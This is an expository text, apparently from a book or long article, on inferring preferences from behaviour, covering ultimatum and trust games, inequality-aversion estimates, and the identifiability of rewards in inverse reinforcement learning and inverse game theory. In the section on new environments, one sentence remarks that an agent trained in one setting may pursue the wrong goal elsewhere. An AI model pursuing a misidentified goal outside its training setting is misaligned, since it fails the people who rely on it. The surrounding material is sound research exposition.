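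If we know nothing about a sender's beliefs, she might expect investing to leave her anywhere from $12 better off to $12 worse off. With a weight of 0.117 on each dollar, the further satisfaction could be anywhere from about −1.07 to 1.74. If we assume that senders expect the responder to return at least as much when they invest as when they don't, the most they can expect to lose is $6, and the upper limit falls to about 1.04.

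Assuming rational expectations narrows the range further but still doesn't yield a single answer. If every sender has the same beliefs, the share who invest provides only one equation for two unknowns, the weight on money and the level of further satisfaction. Each possible weight on money fits with one level of further satisfaction, so the identified set is a line.

Differences in senders' stated beliefs provide the missing information. Senders who expected more in return were more likely to invest, which reveals the weight on money. The estimated weight is 0.117 (standard error 0.065), and the estimated further satisfaction is 0.569 (standard error 0.241). These estimates lie within both sets of bounds and close to the line. Lying within the bounds only weakly supports the stated beliefs, because the wider bounds allow every possible belief and all the senders reported beliefs that satisfied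 the narrower assumption. Without the stated beliefs, the bounds on the further satisfaction at the same weight on money include zero, so senders may not have liked investing for its own sake at all.

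## What a rejected offer reveals about the responder

The responder in an ultimatum game knows what each of her choices will bring, so her decision doesn't depend on the kind of beliefs that made the proposer's offers ambiguous. If she wants only money and the game ends there, she will accept any positive offer. If she refuses one, an observer can infer that she wants something besides money, unless she made a mistake.

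### Acceptance thresholds

Experimenters often ask responders to accept or reject every possible offer before learning which one the proposer made. The answers show the lowest offer a responder will take, called her *acceptance threshold*. Bellemare and colleagues, who used this method with their Dutch panel, cite conflicting evidence on whether people respond to such a list as they would to a real offer. One study of ultimatum games found no significant difference, but another found a significant difference in games with only two possible offers.

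A responder's threshold puts bounds on *α*, her dislike of being behind in the Fehr-Schmidt utility function. If she refuses an offer, both players get nothing, so her utility is 0. Accepting 20 of 100 leaves her 60 behind, for a utility of 20 − 60*α*, so if she refuses that offer, *α* is at least 1/3. Accepting 30 gives her a utility of 30 − 40*α*, so if she accepts, *α* is at most 3/4. In general, she refuses an offer of *c* below half if *α* is above *c*/(100 − 2*c*).

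| Highest offer refused | Lowest offer accepted | Range of *α* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.125 to 0.33 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.33 to 0.75 |
| 30 | 40 | 0.75 to 2 |
| 40 | 50 | 2 or more |

The last range has no upper limit because an equal split leaves no inequality to dislike, so a responder accepts it however large *α* is. Offers between 40 and 50 would narrow the range, but slowly, because large differences in *α* change the lowest acceptable offer only slightly. A responder with an *α* of 3 accepts anything above about 43, and one with an *α* of 30 accepts anything above about 49.

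Refusals reveal very little about *β*, the dislike of being ahead. A responder would turn down 70 of 100 only if 70 − 40*β* were negative, which requires a *β* above 1.75. Anyone with a *β* above 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead by a dollar. Yet about a third of the Dutch responders refused 700 points out of 1,000. Some may have misunderstood the task, but responders in Papua New Guinea also commonly refused more than half. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* suggests that those in Papua New Guinea may have disliked the inequality even though it favoured them, or may not have wanted to owe a favour that would be hard to return.

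### Responders who accept everything

GARP can't test responders, because they choose each time between a different division and nothing, and such choices never form a cycle. Castillo and colleagues instead tested whether responders had quasi-monotone preferences, which the researchers had also assumed for proposers. A responder with these preferences accepts any offer that gives her at least as much as the proposer. If she accepts $10 when the proposer keeps $30, she must also accept $15 when he keeps $33, because her payment has risen by more than his.

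The 83 Georgetown students each made 117 decisions as responders, 13 in each of the nine games. Fifty-four (65 per cent) never violated the condition, and 90 per cent violated it at most five times. The students averaged 2.4 violations, compared with 8.2 for simulated responders with thresholds drawn at random from those of real subjects.

But 31 students (37 per cent) accepted every offer, and someone who never refuses can't fail this test. Of the 52 who refused at least one offer, only 23 (44 per cent) passed. Much of the headline figure therefore comes from students whose choices were easy to reconcile with almost any objective.

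A subject who accepts every offer could be selfish, or she could be maximising the total payment or her own payment plus any positive multiple of the proposer's, since accepting beats getting nothing on all of these objectives. She can dislike being behind only slightly, because taking $1 when the proposer keeps $59 implies an *α* of at most 1/58. Her *β* could be anything up to 1, so her responses don't help predict whether she would keep the whole sum or give half of it away as a dictator.

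Castillo and colleagues also tested *convexity*. A responder with convex preferences who finds two divisions at least as good as nothing must also accept any mixture of them. For example, if she accepts $10 when the proposer keeps $20, she must accept $1 when he keeps $2. Sixty-three per cent of the students violated this stricter condition, most of them at least six times. The only students who satisfied it were the 31 who accepted every offer.

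This is evidence against the Fehr-Schmidt function. When *β* is at most 1, the function implies that a responder accepts whenever her payment is at least *α*/(1 + *α*) times the proposer's, regardless of the stakes. That rule satisfies convexity, so nobody who refused an offer followed it exactly across all nine games. Seven students came close, with no more than five violations. For the rest, a value of *α* inferred from one game would mispredict some decisions in the others.

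Other forms of inequality aversion remain possible. Castillo and colleagues consider a responder whose utility is her payment in dollars minus the distance between her share of the total and one-half. She accepts $1 when the proposer keeps $2, because 1 − 1/6 is positive, but refuses 10 cents when he keeps 20, because 0.1 − 1/6 is negative. Her share is one-third in both cases, but the money compensates her for the inequality only when the amounts are large enough. The curvature in the Dutch estimates of *α* suggests the same.

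### Reputation, inequality and revenge

A selfish responder may refuse an offer to get more money later. Suppose a proposer offers her 20 out of 100 today and will return tomorrow with another 100 to divide. If she expects him to offer 50 tomorrow if she refuses today, but only 20 if she accepts, she earns 50 by refusing today and accepting tomorrow, compared with 40 by accepting both times. Her choice then depends again on her beliefs about the proposer.

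Experimenters try to exclude reputation as a motive for rejecting offers by having anonymous strangers play once. Fehr and Schmidt (2000) argue in *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* that this rules out long-term self-interest as an explanation. The design does remove any actual gain from a reputation, but a subject may still follow a habit of refusing bad deals that serves her well in daily life, where she meets the same people again. In a single anonymous game, that habit and a real taste for punishing greed would produce the same refusals.

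Even when her reputation is not at stake, a responder who rejects 20 out of 100 may dislike the unequal split itself, or she may want to punish the proposer for choosing it. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, separated these motives with a mini-ultimatum game, in which the proposer could choose between only two offers. One offer always gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2, while the other varied.

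| The proposer's other option (proposer/responder) | Responders who refused 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44.4% |
| 2/8 | 26.7% |
| 8/2, so no real choice | 18% |
| 10/0 | 8.9% |

In each version, a responder who is offered 8/2 chooses between the same two outcomes, so any utility function defined only over the two payments predicts the same choice. The differences in refusal rates therefore rule out every such function as a full account of these refusals, including selfishness, concern for the smaller payment, and inequality aversion. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, refusing 8/2 requires an *α* of at least 1/3. An analyst who ran only the first version would conclude that 44 per cent of people have an *α* that high, but one who ran only the last would conclude that 9 per cent do.

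Punishment of unkind intentions can't explain every refusal either. A proposer who has no alternative to 8/2 isn't being unkind by offering it, but 18 per cent of responders refused it. Some of these refusals may have been mistakes, since 9 per cent refused even when 8/2 was the kinder of the two possible offers. Falk and colleagues concluded in the working-paper version that models based only on intentions or only on payments fail, and that models need both.

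Sen's dinner guest chose a different apple when one he wouldn't have taken was removed. The responder's choice also depends on an option that nobody takes, but that option is the proposer's. An analyst could still describe her as maximising a utility function by treating "8/2 when 5/5 was possible" and "8/2 when 10/0 was possible" as different outcomes. But the analyst would then be unable to use her refusals in one version to predict what she will do in another without adding a theory of how the proposer's alternatives matter.

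### Refusals that leave the gap unchanged

Another experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, described in Fehr and Schmidt's review, varied the effect of a refusal. Proposers chose between 5/5 and 8/2. When a refusal left both players with nothing, 56 per cent of responders refused 8/2. In a second version, a refusal took 2 from each player, turning 8/2 into 6/0. The responder was 6 behind either way, so someone who disliked only the gap would accept the offer and keep her 2, but 19 per cent still refused.

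Fehr and Schmidt infer that about a third of the refusals in the ordinary game fit a pure taste for punishment. The true share may well be higher, because the second version also made punishment less effective. Refusing costs the responder 2 in both versions, but it takes 8 from the proposer in the ordinary game and only 2 in the second version. A vengeful responder might therefore refuse the offer in the ordinary game and accept it in the second version.

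A similar problem affects their comparison of two public goods games in which group members could pay to reduce the earnings of people who had contributed nothing. About 25 per cent of subjects punished when each unit they spent removed one unit from the other person's earnings, which left the gap between their earnings unchanged. About 36 per cent punished when each unit removed three. The higher rate let punishers narrow the gap, but it also made revenge cheaper.

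Fehr and Schmidt point out that an unequal division could by itself provoke a wish to hurt the other player, regardless of that player's intentions. Someone with this wish would pay to reduce a richer player's earnings even if the gap didn't shrink and even if the richer player hadn't chosen the division.

Experimenters can test this by letting a computer make the offers. In 1995, Sally Blount found that responders accepted lower offers from a random device than from a proposer, but did not accept lower offers from a neutral third party than from a proposer. Her design had problems, including deceiving some subjects about who made the offers. Theo Offerman avoided these problems in a later experiment and found that subjects were 67 per cent more likely to reduce another player's payoff after that player had chosen to hurt them than after a computer had made the same choice. Some subjects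 reduced the other player's payoff even when the computer had chosen, so intentions were again only part of the explanation.

A responder's choice can also depend on what she thinks the proposer knows. John Kagel, Chung Kim and Donald Moser had subjects bargain over 100 chips, and in one treatment each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. An equal division of the money would have given the responder 75 chips. Responders refused unequal divisions of the money much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the different values. The responder's choice is therefore independent of her beliefs only if she cares only about the payments. If she also judges the proposer, an observer needs to know what she believes about him to interpret her choice.

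### Does α carry over to other games?

In their 1999 theory, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 per cent of people have an *α* of 0, 30 per cent 0.5, 30 per cent 1 and 10 per cent 4. They paired these values with the distribution of *β* described earlier and argued that the same population could account for behaviour in several games besides the ultimatum game. Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked disputed this in *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* (2010). They argued that ultimatum data do not determine such a distribution, so Fehr and Schmidt had considerable freedom in choosing it, and that the two had not kept to the same distribution in later work.

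Fehr and Schmidt replied in *On Inequity Aversion* (2010) that the criticism was unfounded. They said the original numbers were a rough calibration, meant to show that one plausible distribution was consistent with results from many games, and that the later distribution was a simplification.

The bounds on *α* support Binmore and Shaked's point about identification. A responder who refuses 40 and accepts 50 might have an *α* of 4 or of 40, and her refusals barely constrain *β*. Inferring *β* from proposers' offers requires an assumption about what the proposers believe. Fehr and Schmidt's more modest claim can still be true, but a single distribution that fits several games is weaker evidence when the analyst has some freedom to choose it.

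Measuring both parameters for each person removes much of that freedom. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006) had 72 students play four games, each starting with $20 at stake. The students received no feedback until the end, when the experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen game. Fehr and Schmidt had called this kind of comparison, of the same person's choices across games, "one of the most interesting tests of our theory".

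Each subject's *α* came from her acceptance threshold in an ultimatum game with offers in whole dollars. Her *β* came from a modified dictator game, in which she chose between keeping $20 while the other person got nothing and both of them getting $*x*, for every whole number *x* from 0 to 20. Keeping the $20 has a utility of 20 − 20*β*, so someone who is indifferent at *x* has a *β* of 1 − *x*/20. Subjects switched to equal payments at about $11 on average, which implies a *β* of roughly 0.45 to 0.5.

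These estimates yield predictions for the other two games. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, each player got $14 if both cooperated. If the second player defected after the first had cooperated, she got $17 and left the first with $7. Defecting gives her a utility of 17 − 10*β*, so she should cooperate if her *β* is above 0.3. Anyone who strictly preferred $14 each to $20 for herself should therefore cooperate here.

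The fourth game was a public goods game, in which every dollar a player contributed paid 70 cents to each of the two players. Contributing another dollar costs a player who is ahead 30 cents and narrows her lead by a dollar. She should therefore match the other player's contribution if her *β* is above 0.3, the same cutoff as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The model predicted the group's behaviour fairly well, but several of the correlations it implied for individuals did not appear. A subject's estimated *α* and *β* explained very little of what she did in the other games. Both results are possible because estimates from people's earlier choices can correctly predict how many of them will cooperate in a game without correctly predicting which ones. In the published version, Blanco and colleagues (2011) suggest that the model captures different motives in different games, and that these motives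 are only weakly correlated within the same person.

The experiments on intentions make this explanation plausible. Someone who refuses low offers because greed angers her will get a high *α*, but that number doesn't measure how she feels about inequality that nobody chose. Noise could also produce part of the pattern. Each subject played each game only once, so a careless answer could distort the estimate for that subject but barely change the group average. Blanco and colleagues dropped 11 subjects whose answers had no single switching point, but a subject can switch only once and still do so at a point that doesn't reflect her preferences. Repeating the ultimatum decisions on another day would show how much of the mismatch between games also appears when subjects play the same game twice.

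## Inferring rewards from sequences of actions

The responder in an ultimatum game makes one decision, which ends the game, whereas a courier crossing a city makes dozens, and each turn determines which streets she can take next. She may take a street because she likes it or because of where it leads, and an observer who sees only her route has to infer which.

Computer scientists model such problems as *Markov decision processes*. At each step the agent is in a *state*, such as a junction, and takes an *action*, such as turning left. The action leads to a next state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent then receives a *reward*, a number *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that can depend on the state, the action and the next state. A *discount factor* *γ*, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 when it comes one step later and 8.1 when it comes two steps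 later. The agent's total is

*R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …,

and an optimal policy makes the expected total as large as possible from every state.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from a policy or from samples of behaviour, reversing *reinforcement learning*, which searches for a good policy given a reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the inverse problem in 2000 and acknowledged then that many reward functions can fit the same policy. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Researchers who only want a machine to imitate a demonstrator can tolerate this ambiguity if the imitation works, but it matters much more to anyone who wants to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

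### Moving a reward along a route

Suppose the courier can take either of two routes, each with two steps. The right-hand route gives a reward of 6 on the first step and nothing on the second. The left-hand route gives nothing on the first step and 10 on the second. Without discounting, the left-hand route has the higher total, 10, so she takes it. If the left-hand route gave 5 on each step instead, its total would still be 10 and she would make the same choice. For the same reason, we can't tell from a student's attendance whether she enjoys each year of her degree or only wants the certificate.

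*Potential shaping* is the general form of this change. Pick any number Φ(*s*) for each state, called its potential, and define a new reward

*R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

The agent receives a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. When we sum the discounted rewards along a route, each bonus cancels the later loss, and only the potential of the starting state remains. Every route from the same start therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to switch. In the courier's case, the halfway point on the left has a potential of 5 and every other state has zero.

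With discounting, the early reward has to be a little smaller. If *γ* is 0.9, the shaped rewards on the left-hand route are 4.5 and 5, and their discounted total is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The original reward of 10 on the second step has the same discounted value, 0.9 × 10 = 9.

### Redistributing rewards over next states

Rewards are also ambiguous when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. Its expected reward is 5 if X gives a reward of 10 and Y gives 0, if X gives 0 and Y gives 10, or if both give 5. An agent that maximises its expected total reward acts the same way in all three cases, so its behaviour can't show whether it prefers X, prefers Y or values them equally.

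This kind of change is called *redistribution over next states*. It can raise the reward for reaching one next state and lower the reward for another, as long as each action's expected reward stays the same. It can also change the reward for an impossible transition to any value. If an action never leads to state Z, the agent's behaviour gives no evidence about the reward for reaching Z by that action.

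If the odds change to 90 per cent for X and 10 per cent for Y, the three reward functions no longer agree.

| Reward for X, reward for Y | Value at 50/50 | Value at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 0, 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the agent can instead take a safe action worth 6, it will choose the safe action at even odds under all three reward functions. At the new odds, it will take the gamble only under the first reward function.

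Many researchers avoid this ambiguity by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action, so they record the gamble as worth 5. That value is correct only at even odds and is not enough to predict the agent's behaviour at other odds.

### What a policy determines

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under the standard choice models. They assume the observer knows the agent's full policy, so none of the ambiguity comes from limited data. They also assume she knows the discount factor and the probability of each next state.

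One of these models applies the logit formula to whole plans. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected total if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. A noisy-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to e^(*βQ*(*s*, *a*)), where *β* is again its precision. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same noisy-rational policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution over next states, or both. This holds when the observer knows *β*. If she doesn't, she also can't recover the scale of the rewards, as with choices between single options.

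They prove the same result for another common model, in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour random. Such an agent tends to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. A traveller with this objective might choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections she could miss.

An exactly optimal agent reveals much less. Its policy shows which actions are best in each state, but not by how much. If the courier always goes left, the right-hand route might be almost as good or far worse. If there were a third route, the observer also couldn't tell which of the other two she would take if her favourite were closed. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour can always leave the ranking of policies ambiguous, except when there is only one state with two actions. Even identifying all the best policies requires an agent that uses every optimal action, since one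 that always breaks ties the same way doesn't reveal the others.

The noisy-rational agent reveals more because we can use the logit formula to infer differences in value from how often it makes mistakes, as with single choices. If the courier follows this formula with precision 1 and goes left on 95 per cent of days, the left route must be worth about 3 more than the right.

### Which ambiguities matter in a new environment

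Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in the environment where the observer watched the agent exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution, and multiplication by a positive number. An observer with the right model of a noisy-rational agent can therefore use any reward function that fits the agent's behavior, as long as she uses it in the same environment.

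The two changes fail in different ways when the environment changes.

| Difference between the reward functions | New odds, same discount factor | New discount factor, same odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a positive number | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Can change the best policy |
| Redistribution over next states | Can change the best policy | Harmless |

The courier example shows why shaping depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left-hand route is worth 9 whether its rewards are 0 then 10 or 4.5 then 5. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth 5 in the first case and 7 in the second. The right-hand route is still worth 6, so a courier would switch to it only under the first reward function. Similarly, an agent may behave well in the setting where it was trained but pursue the wrong goal elsewhere.

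Skalse and Abate prove that small changes can cause large errors. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two rank all policies in opposite orders. If the odds for even one action differ at all between the old and new environments, the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions never affect what happens next.

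Extreme rewards make this possible. Suppose X gives a reward of 1,005 and Y gives −995, so the gamble is worth 5 at even odds. If the chance of X rises to 51 per cent, the gamble's value rises to 25. If the two rewards are swapped, the same change in odds lowers its value to −15. If an observer knows that both rewards lie between 0 and 10, a change of one percentage point in the odds can move the value by at most 0.1. She must get these limits from what she knows about the agent's possible rewards, because the agent's behaviour fits the extreme values just as well.

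### Watching the agent in several environments

Recording more behaviour in the same environment makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove these ambiguities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for one common method and a reward function built from known features, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of recorded demonstrations. But they weight the error in each direction by how strongly behaviour depends on the reward in that direction. If changing the reward in some direction doesn't affect behaviour, errors in that direction get no weight, and the estimate can stay wrong there however many demonstrations are recorded.

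A new environment can supply the missing information. Suppose an observer watches a noisy-rational agent choose between the gamble over X and Y and a safe action that she knows is worth 6. From the agent's choices at even odds, she works out that the gamble is worth 5, and at odds of 90 to 10 she finds that it is worth 9. If *x* and *y* are the rewards for X and Y,

0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 5 and 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 9.

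Only *x* = 10 and *y* = 0 satisfy both equations, so one change in the odds has shrunk a large identified set to a single point.

Changing the discount factor does the same for potential shaping. Suppose the observer knows that the courier's right-hand route is worth 6, but doesn't know the rewards on the left-hand route. If these are *x* on the first step and *y* on the second, the courier's choices at a discount factor of 0.9 reveal that *x* + 0.9*y* = 9, and her choices at 0.5 reveal that *x* + 0.5*y* = 5. Subtracting gives 0.4*y* = 4, so *y* is 10 and *x* is 0, and the observer can rule out the shaped rewards of 4.5 and 5.

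An experimenter can't easily change how patient someone is, but she can get a similar effect by ending the task at random. If there is a known chance that the task will stop after each step, the agent values later rewards less, just as it would with a lower discount factor.

Exact maximisers require more work, because each environment reveals only which option is better. The experimenter has to vary the odds until the agent switches, as economists do with gambles. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal policies under every possible set of odds resolves this kind of ambiguity, except for the scale of the rewards and a constant added to all of them. Skalse and Abate report that Haoyang Cao and colleagues reduced the ambiguity for noisy agents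 in 2021 by combining several environments.

These methods all require the agent to use the same reward function and decision rule everywhere. If the courier hurries when she knows the task may end early, the observer will combine equations that describe two different ways of choosing.

### When the decision rule is unknown

In all these results, the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They represent a person by a reward function and a *planner*, any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner can include biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs as well as good reasoning. The observer sees the complete policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

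Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Most people would say that he wants money and overestimates his chance of winning. Each of the following accounts predicts the same purchases.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Money | Tries to get it, but overestimates his chance of winning |
| To have as little money as possible | Tries to do badly by his own standard, with the same mistake about the odds |
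| To buy a ticket every Friday | Does exactly what he wants |
| To avoid buying a ticket on Fridays | Always does the opposite of what he wants |
| Nothing | Buys a ticket on Fridays, whatever the reward |

The second account reverses both parts of the first. A planner that maximises *R* chooses the same actions as one that minimises −*R*. The third account gives a reward of 1 for whatever the man does and 0 for anything else, and the fourth reverses it. In the last, the planner ignores the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any objective.

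A helper who knows nothing about the planner could therefore do serious harm. Suppose she must open one of two doors for someone, and one is worth 1 to him and the other −1. Picking the wrong door loses him 2 relative to the right one. Tossing a coin reduces his expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a lower expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the maximum possible.

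### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. In the lottery example, the explanation that someone wants money and misjudges the odds might seem simpler than the strange alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description.

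The shortest program describing a planner and reward function that fit the man's behaviour also gives us his policy, because we can run the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn that policy into an account in which he wants nothing and the planner returns the policy whatever the reward. A few different lines produce an account in which he wants to do exactly what he does. Neither account can therefore be much longer than the shortest one. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only two minus signs, so the intended account and its opposite also have almost the same length.

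The account in which the agent wants nothing stays short even if the agent's behaviour is complicated. Suppose the shortest program that generates the agent's policy specifies a desire for money and a procedure for pursuing it. The goalless account can include the same calculation as an intermediate step and describe the resulting policy as a fixed habit. Someone with a mentalist view of utility would reply that such a habit contains a goal, but that reply depends on how the behaviour is produced, which the policy doesn't show.

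Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended account is probably longer than its rivals, because it has to state how large each bias is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Knowing every price those people would pay doesn't tell us how much of each price was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians in a study by Joan Miller explained the same behaviour differently, and some participants in experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

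A weak point in the proof is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended account is a single symbol and every other account is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the extra lines really be few, but they leave the threshold to intuition. This seems fair for ordinary languages, where reversing a sign or storing a fixed policy takes little code. A language designed to favour the intended account would already contain the answer the observer sought.

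### Do modest assumptions suffice?

One could reply that nobody starts from complete ignorance, and that we can assume people want something and usually act in their own interests. For the lottery player, these assumptions rule out the accounts in which he wants nothing, tries to do badly or always does the opposite of what he wants.

But it doesn't rule out the account in which he is perfectly rational because he wants to buy a ticket every Friday. The more rational we assume people to be, the better this account looks. Watching him in other situations won't refute it either, because the reward function can assign 1 to whatever he does there too. To reject it, we have to assume something about his desires, such as that nobody wants lottery tickets for their own sake, or about his mistakes, such as that people exaggerate small chances.

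Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observations alone can't establish them. But people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, will resolve the remaining ambiguity.

Skalse and Abate's results show that an observer who wrongly models someone as noisy-rational will still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies if the person's behaviour meets a fairly modest condition. In every state, the person must take every action at least occasionally and take the best actions most often, but their mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. This does support the reply, but it has limited use. If people take the best action most often in every state, an observer can find the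 best policy by copying their most frequent action, without inferring a reward function.

An inferred reward function becomes useful when it is applied to other policies or other environments, but these uses tolerate much less error in the model of the agent. If the inferred reward is to rank all policies correctly, the noisy-rational model can be wrong only about the agent's precision, and the model of an exactly optimal agent cannot be wrong at all. With either model, a slight error in the discount factor or the probability of each next state can lead to a very different reward function.

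People also make some mistakes more often than not. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent discounts by the same factor at every step, but people often behave as if they used *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a reward *t* steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + *t*). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits of exercise are worth 30. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth

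−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so the agent buys the membership. On the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home instead.

If an agent buys a gym membership and then goes home without exercising, an observer who assumes a constant discount factor can't explain this as a failure to follow a plan. Going home has zero value, so he must conclude that buying a membership has zero or positive value in itself, and perhaps that she likes owning gym cards. If she foresees that she won't exercise, she won't buy the membership, and he may conclude that she doesn't value the benefits of exercise much. Using the correct discounting rule would avoid these errors, but Skalse and Abate show that even with the correct rule, the behaviour of agents that don't discount by a constant factor generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

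### Several players

When several agents interact, each agent's behaviour also depends on what the others do. *Inverse game theory* is the study of which payoffs could have produced the observed play. The usual choice model is *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The identified set then contains all the payoffs for which the observed play would be an equilibrium. It is called the *feasible payoff set*, or the *feasible reward set* when the game has several steps.

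This set can be so large that the observer can't tell whether the players are cooperating or competing. Suppose two players independently choose Left or Right with equal probability. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

| Player 1's choice, player 2's choice | Cooperative game | Zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|
| Left, Left | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Left, Right | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Right, Left | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
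| Right, Right | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the cooperative game, both players want to match. In the zero-sum game, player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ. If each player picks Left half the time, Left and Right have the same expected payoff for both players in either game, so neither can gain by changing. The observed play is therefore an equilibrium of both games. All four outcomes occur equally often, and watching for longer won't reveal which game is being played.

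Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, note that the zero-sum games that fit some observed play are a subset of the games that fit it. An observer who knows the game is zero-sum can therefore rule out many possibilities, but she needs a reason beyond the observed play to believe this. The games that fit also always include one in which every payoff is zero, so the players are indifferent between all outcomes.

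An observer can learn even less when each player always picks the same action. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) illustrate this with the stag hunt in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one version, each player gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. An observer who sees both players always hunt stag learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The payoffs when both hunt hare could be anything, and so could a player's payoff for hunting stag alone.

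Hunting hare together is also an equilibrium of the original game, because nobody can catch a stag alone. One game that fits the observed play lacks this equilibrium, because both players prefer stag whatever the other does. Another has additional equilibria in which one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare. An observer who picked either game could badly mispredict what the players would do if something disrupted their usual hunt. This problem doesn't arise for a single agent in a fixed environment, where all optimal policies are equally good, but different equilibria of the same game can give the players very different payoffs.

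Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the inferred rewards to fit every equilibrium of the true game, but an observer rarely sees more than one, and computing even one can be impractical. They therefore turn to noisy players, who choose by the logit formula given how the others play. Freihaut and Ramponi treat the resulting equilibrium as unique, but it is only guaranteed to be unique if there is enough noise. In the cooperative game above, players with a precision of 2 have three such equilibria. In one, both players pick each side half the time. In each of the other two, both favour the same side, and each player picks it about 98 per cent of the time.

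Noisy choices don't reveal individual payoffs either. A player's choice frequencies show how much better one action is than another on average, given how often the other player takes each of theirs. In the half-and-half example, Left and Right have equal average value for each player in both games, so noisy players also play the same way in both. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the rewards can be identified up to a constant if the game is zero-sum and each reward is a sum of two parts, one for each player's action. This restriction is strong because, in a game with a single round, it means that a player's best action never depends on what the other player does, which excludes both games in the table.

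### What the work of 2026 adds

Researchers have studied how much play an observer needs to see to estimate the feasible set. Barbara and colleagues prove that when players are in exact equilibrium, no fixed number of observations is enough for every case. If a player never takes an action, that action may be much worse than the one she takes. If she takes it once in a million rounds, it must be exactly as good, because she would otherwise gain by dropping it. A record of a thousand rounds will almost certainly look the same in both cases, but the feasible sets are very different.

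Barbara and colleagues offer two ways around this. The observer can assume that players either never take an action or take it with at least some minimum probability. Or she can include all payoffs for which the observed play is nearly an equilibrium, so that a rare action can be slightly worse than the usual one. For each option, they calculate how many observations are necessary and show that their method needs essentially no more. The second option requires more observations as the observer allows smaller departures from equilibrium.

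An accurate estimate of the feasible set can still contain both the cooperative and the zero-sum game. Distinguishing them requires a change in how one of the players behaves. Suppose player 1 starts picking Left 80 per cent of the time. Player 2 should then favour Left in the cooperative game and Right in the zero-sum game. With a precision of 1, she would pick Left 77 per cent of the time in the first and 23 per cent in the second.

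Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) develop this idea in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* for games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. In one application, wildlife protection, rangers decide how often to patrol each area and poachers decide where to go. The rangers only need to estimate the poacher's reward function accurately enough to choose patrols that work nearly as well as the best possible ones. Bergerault et al. call this condition *strategic identifiability*.

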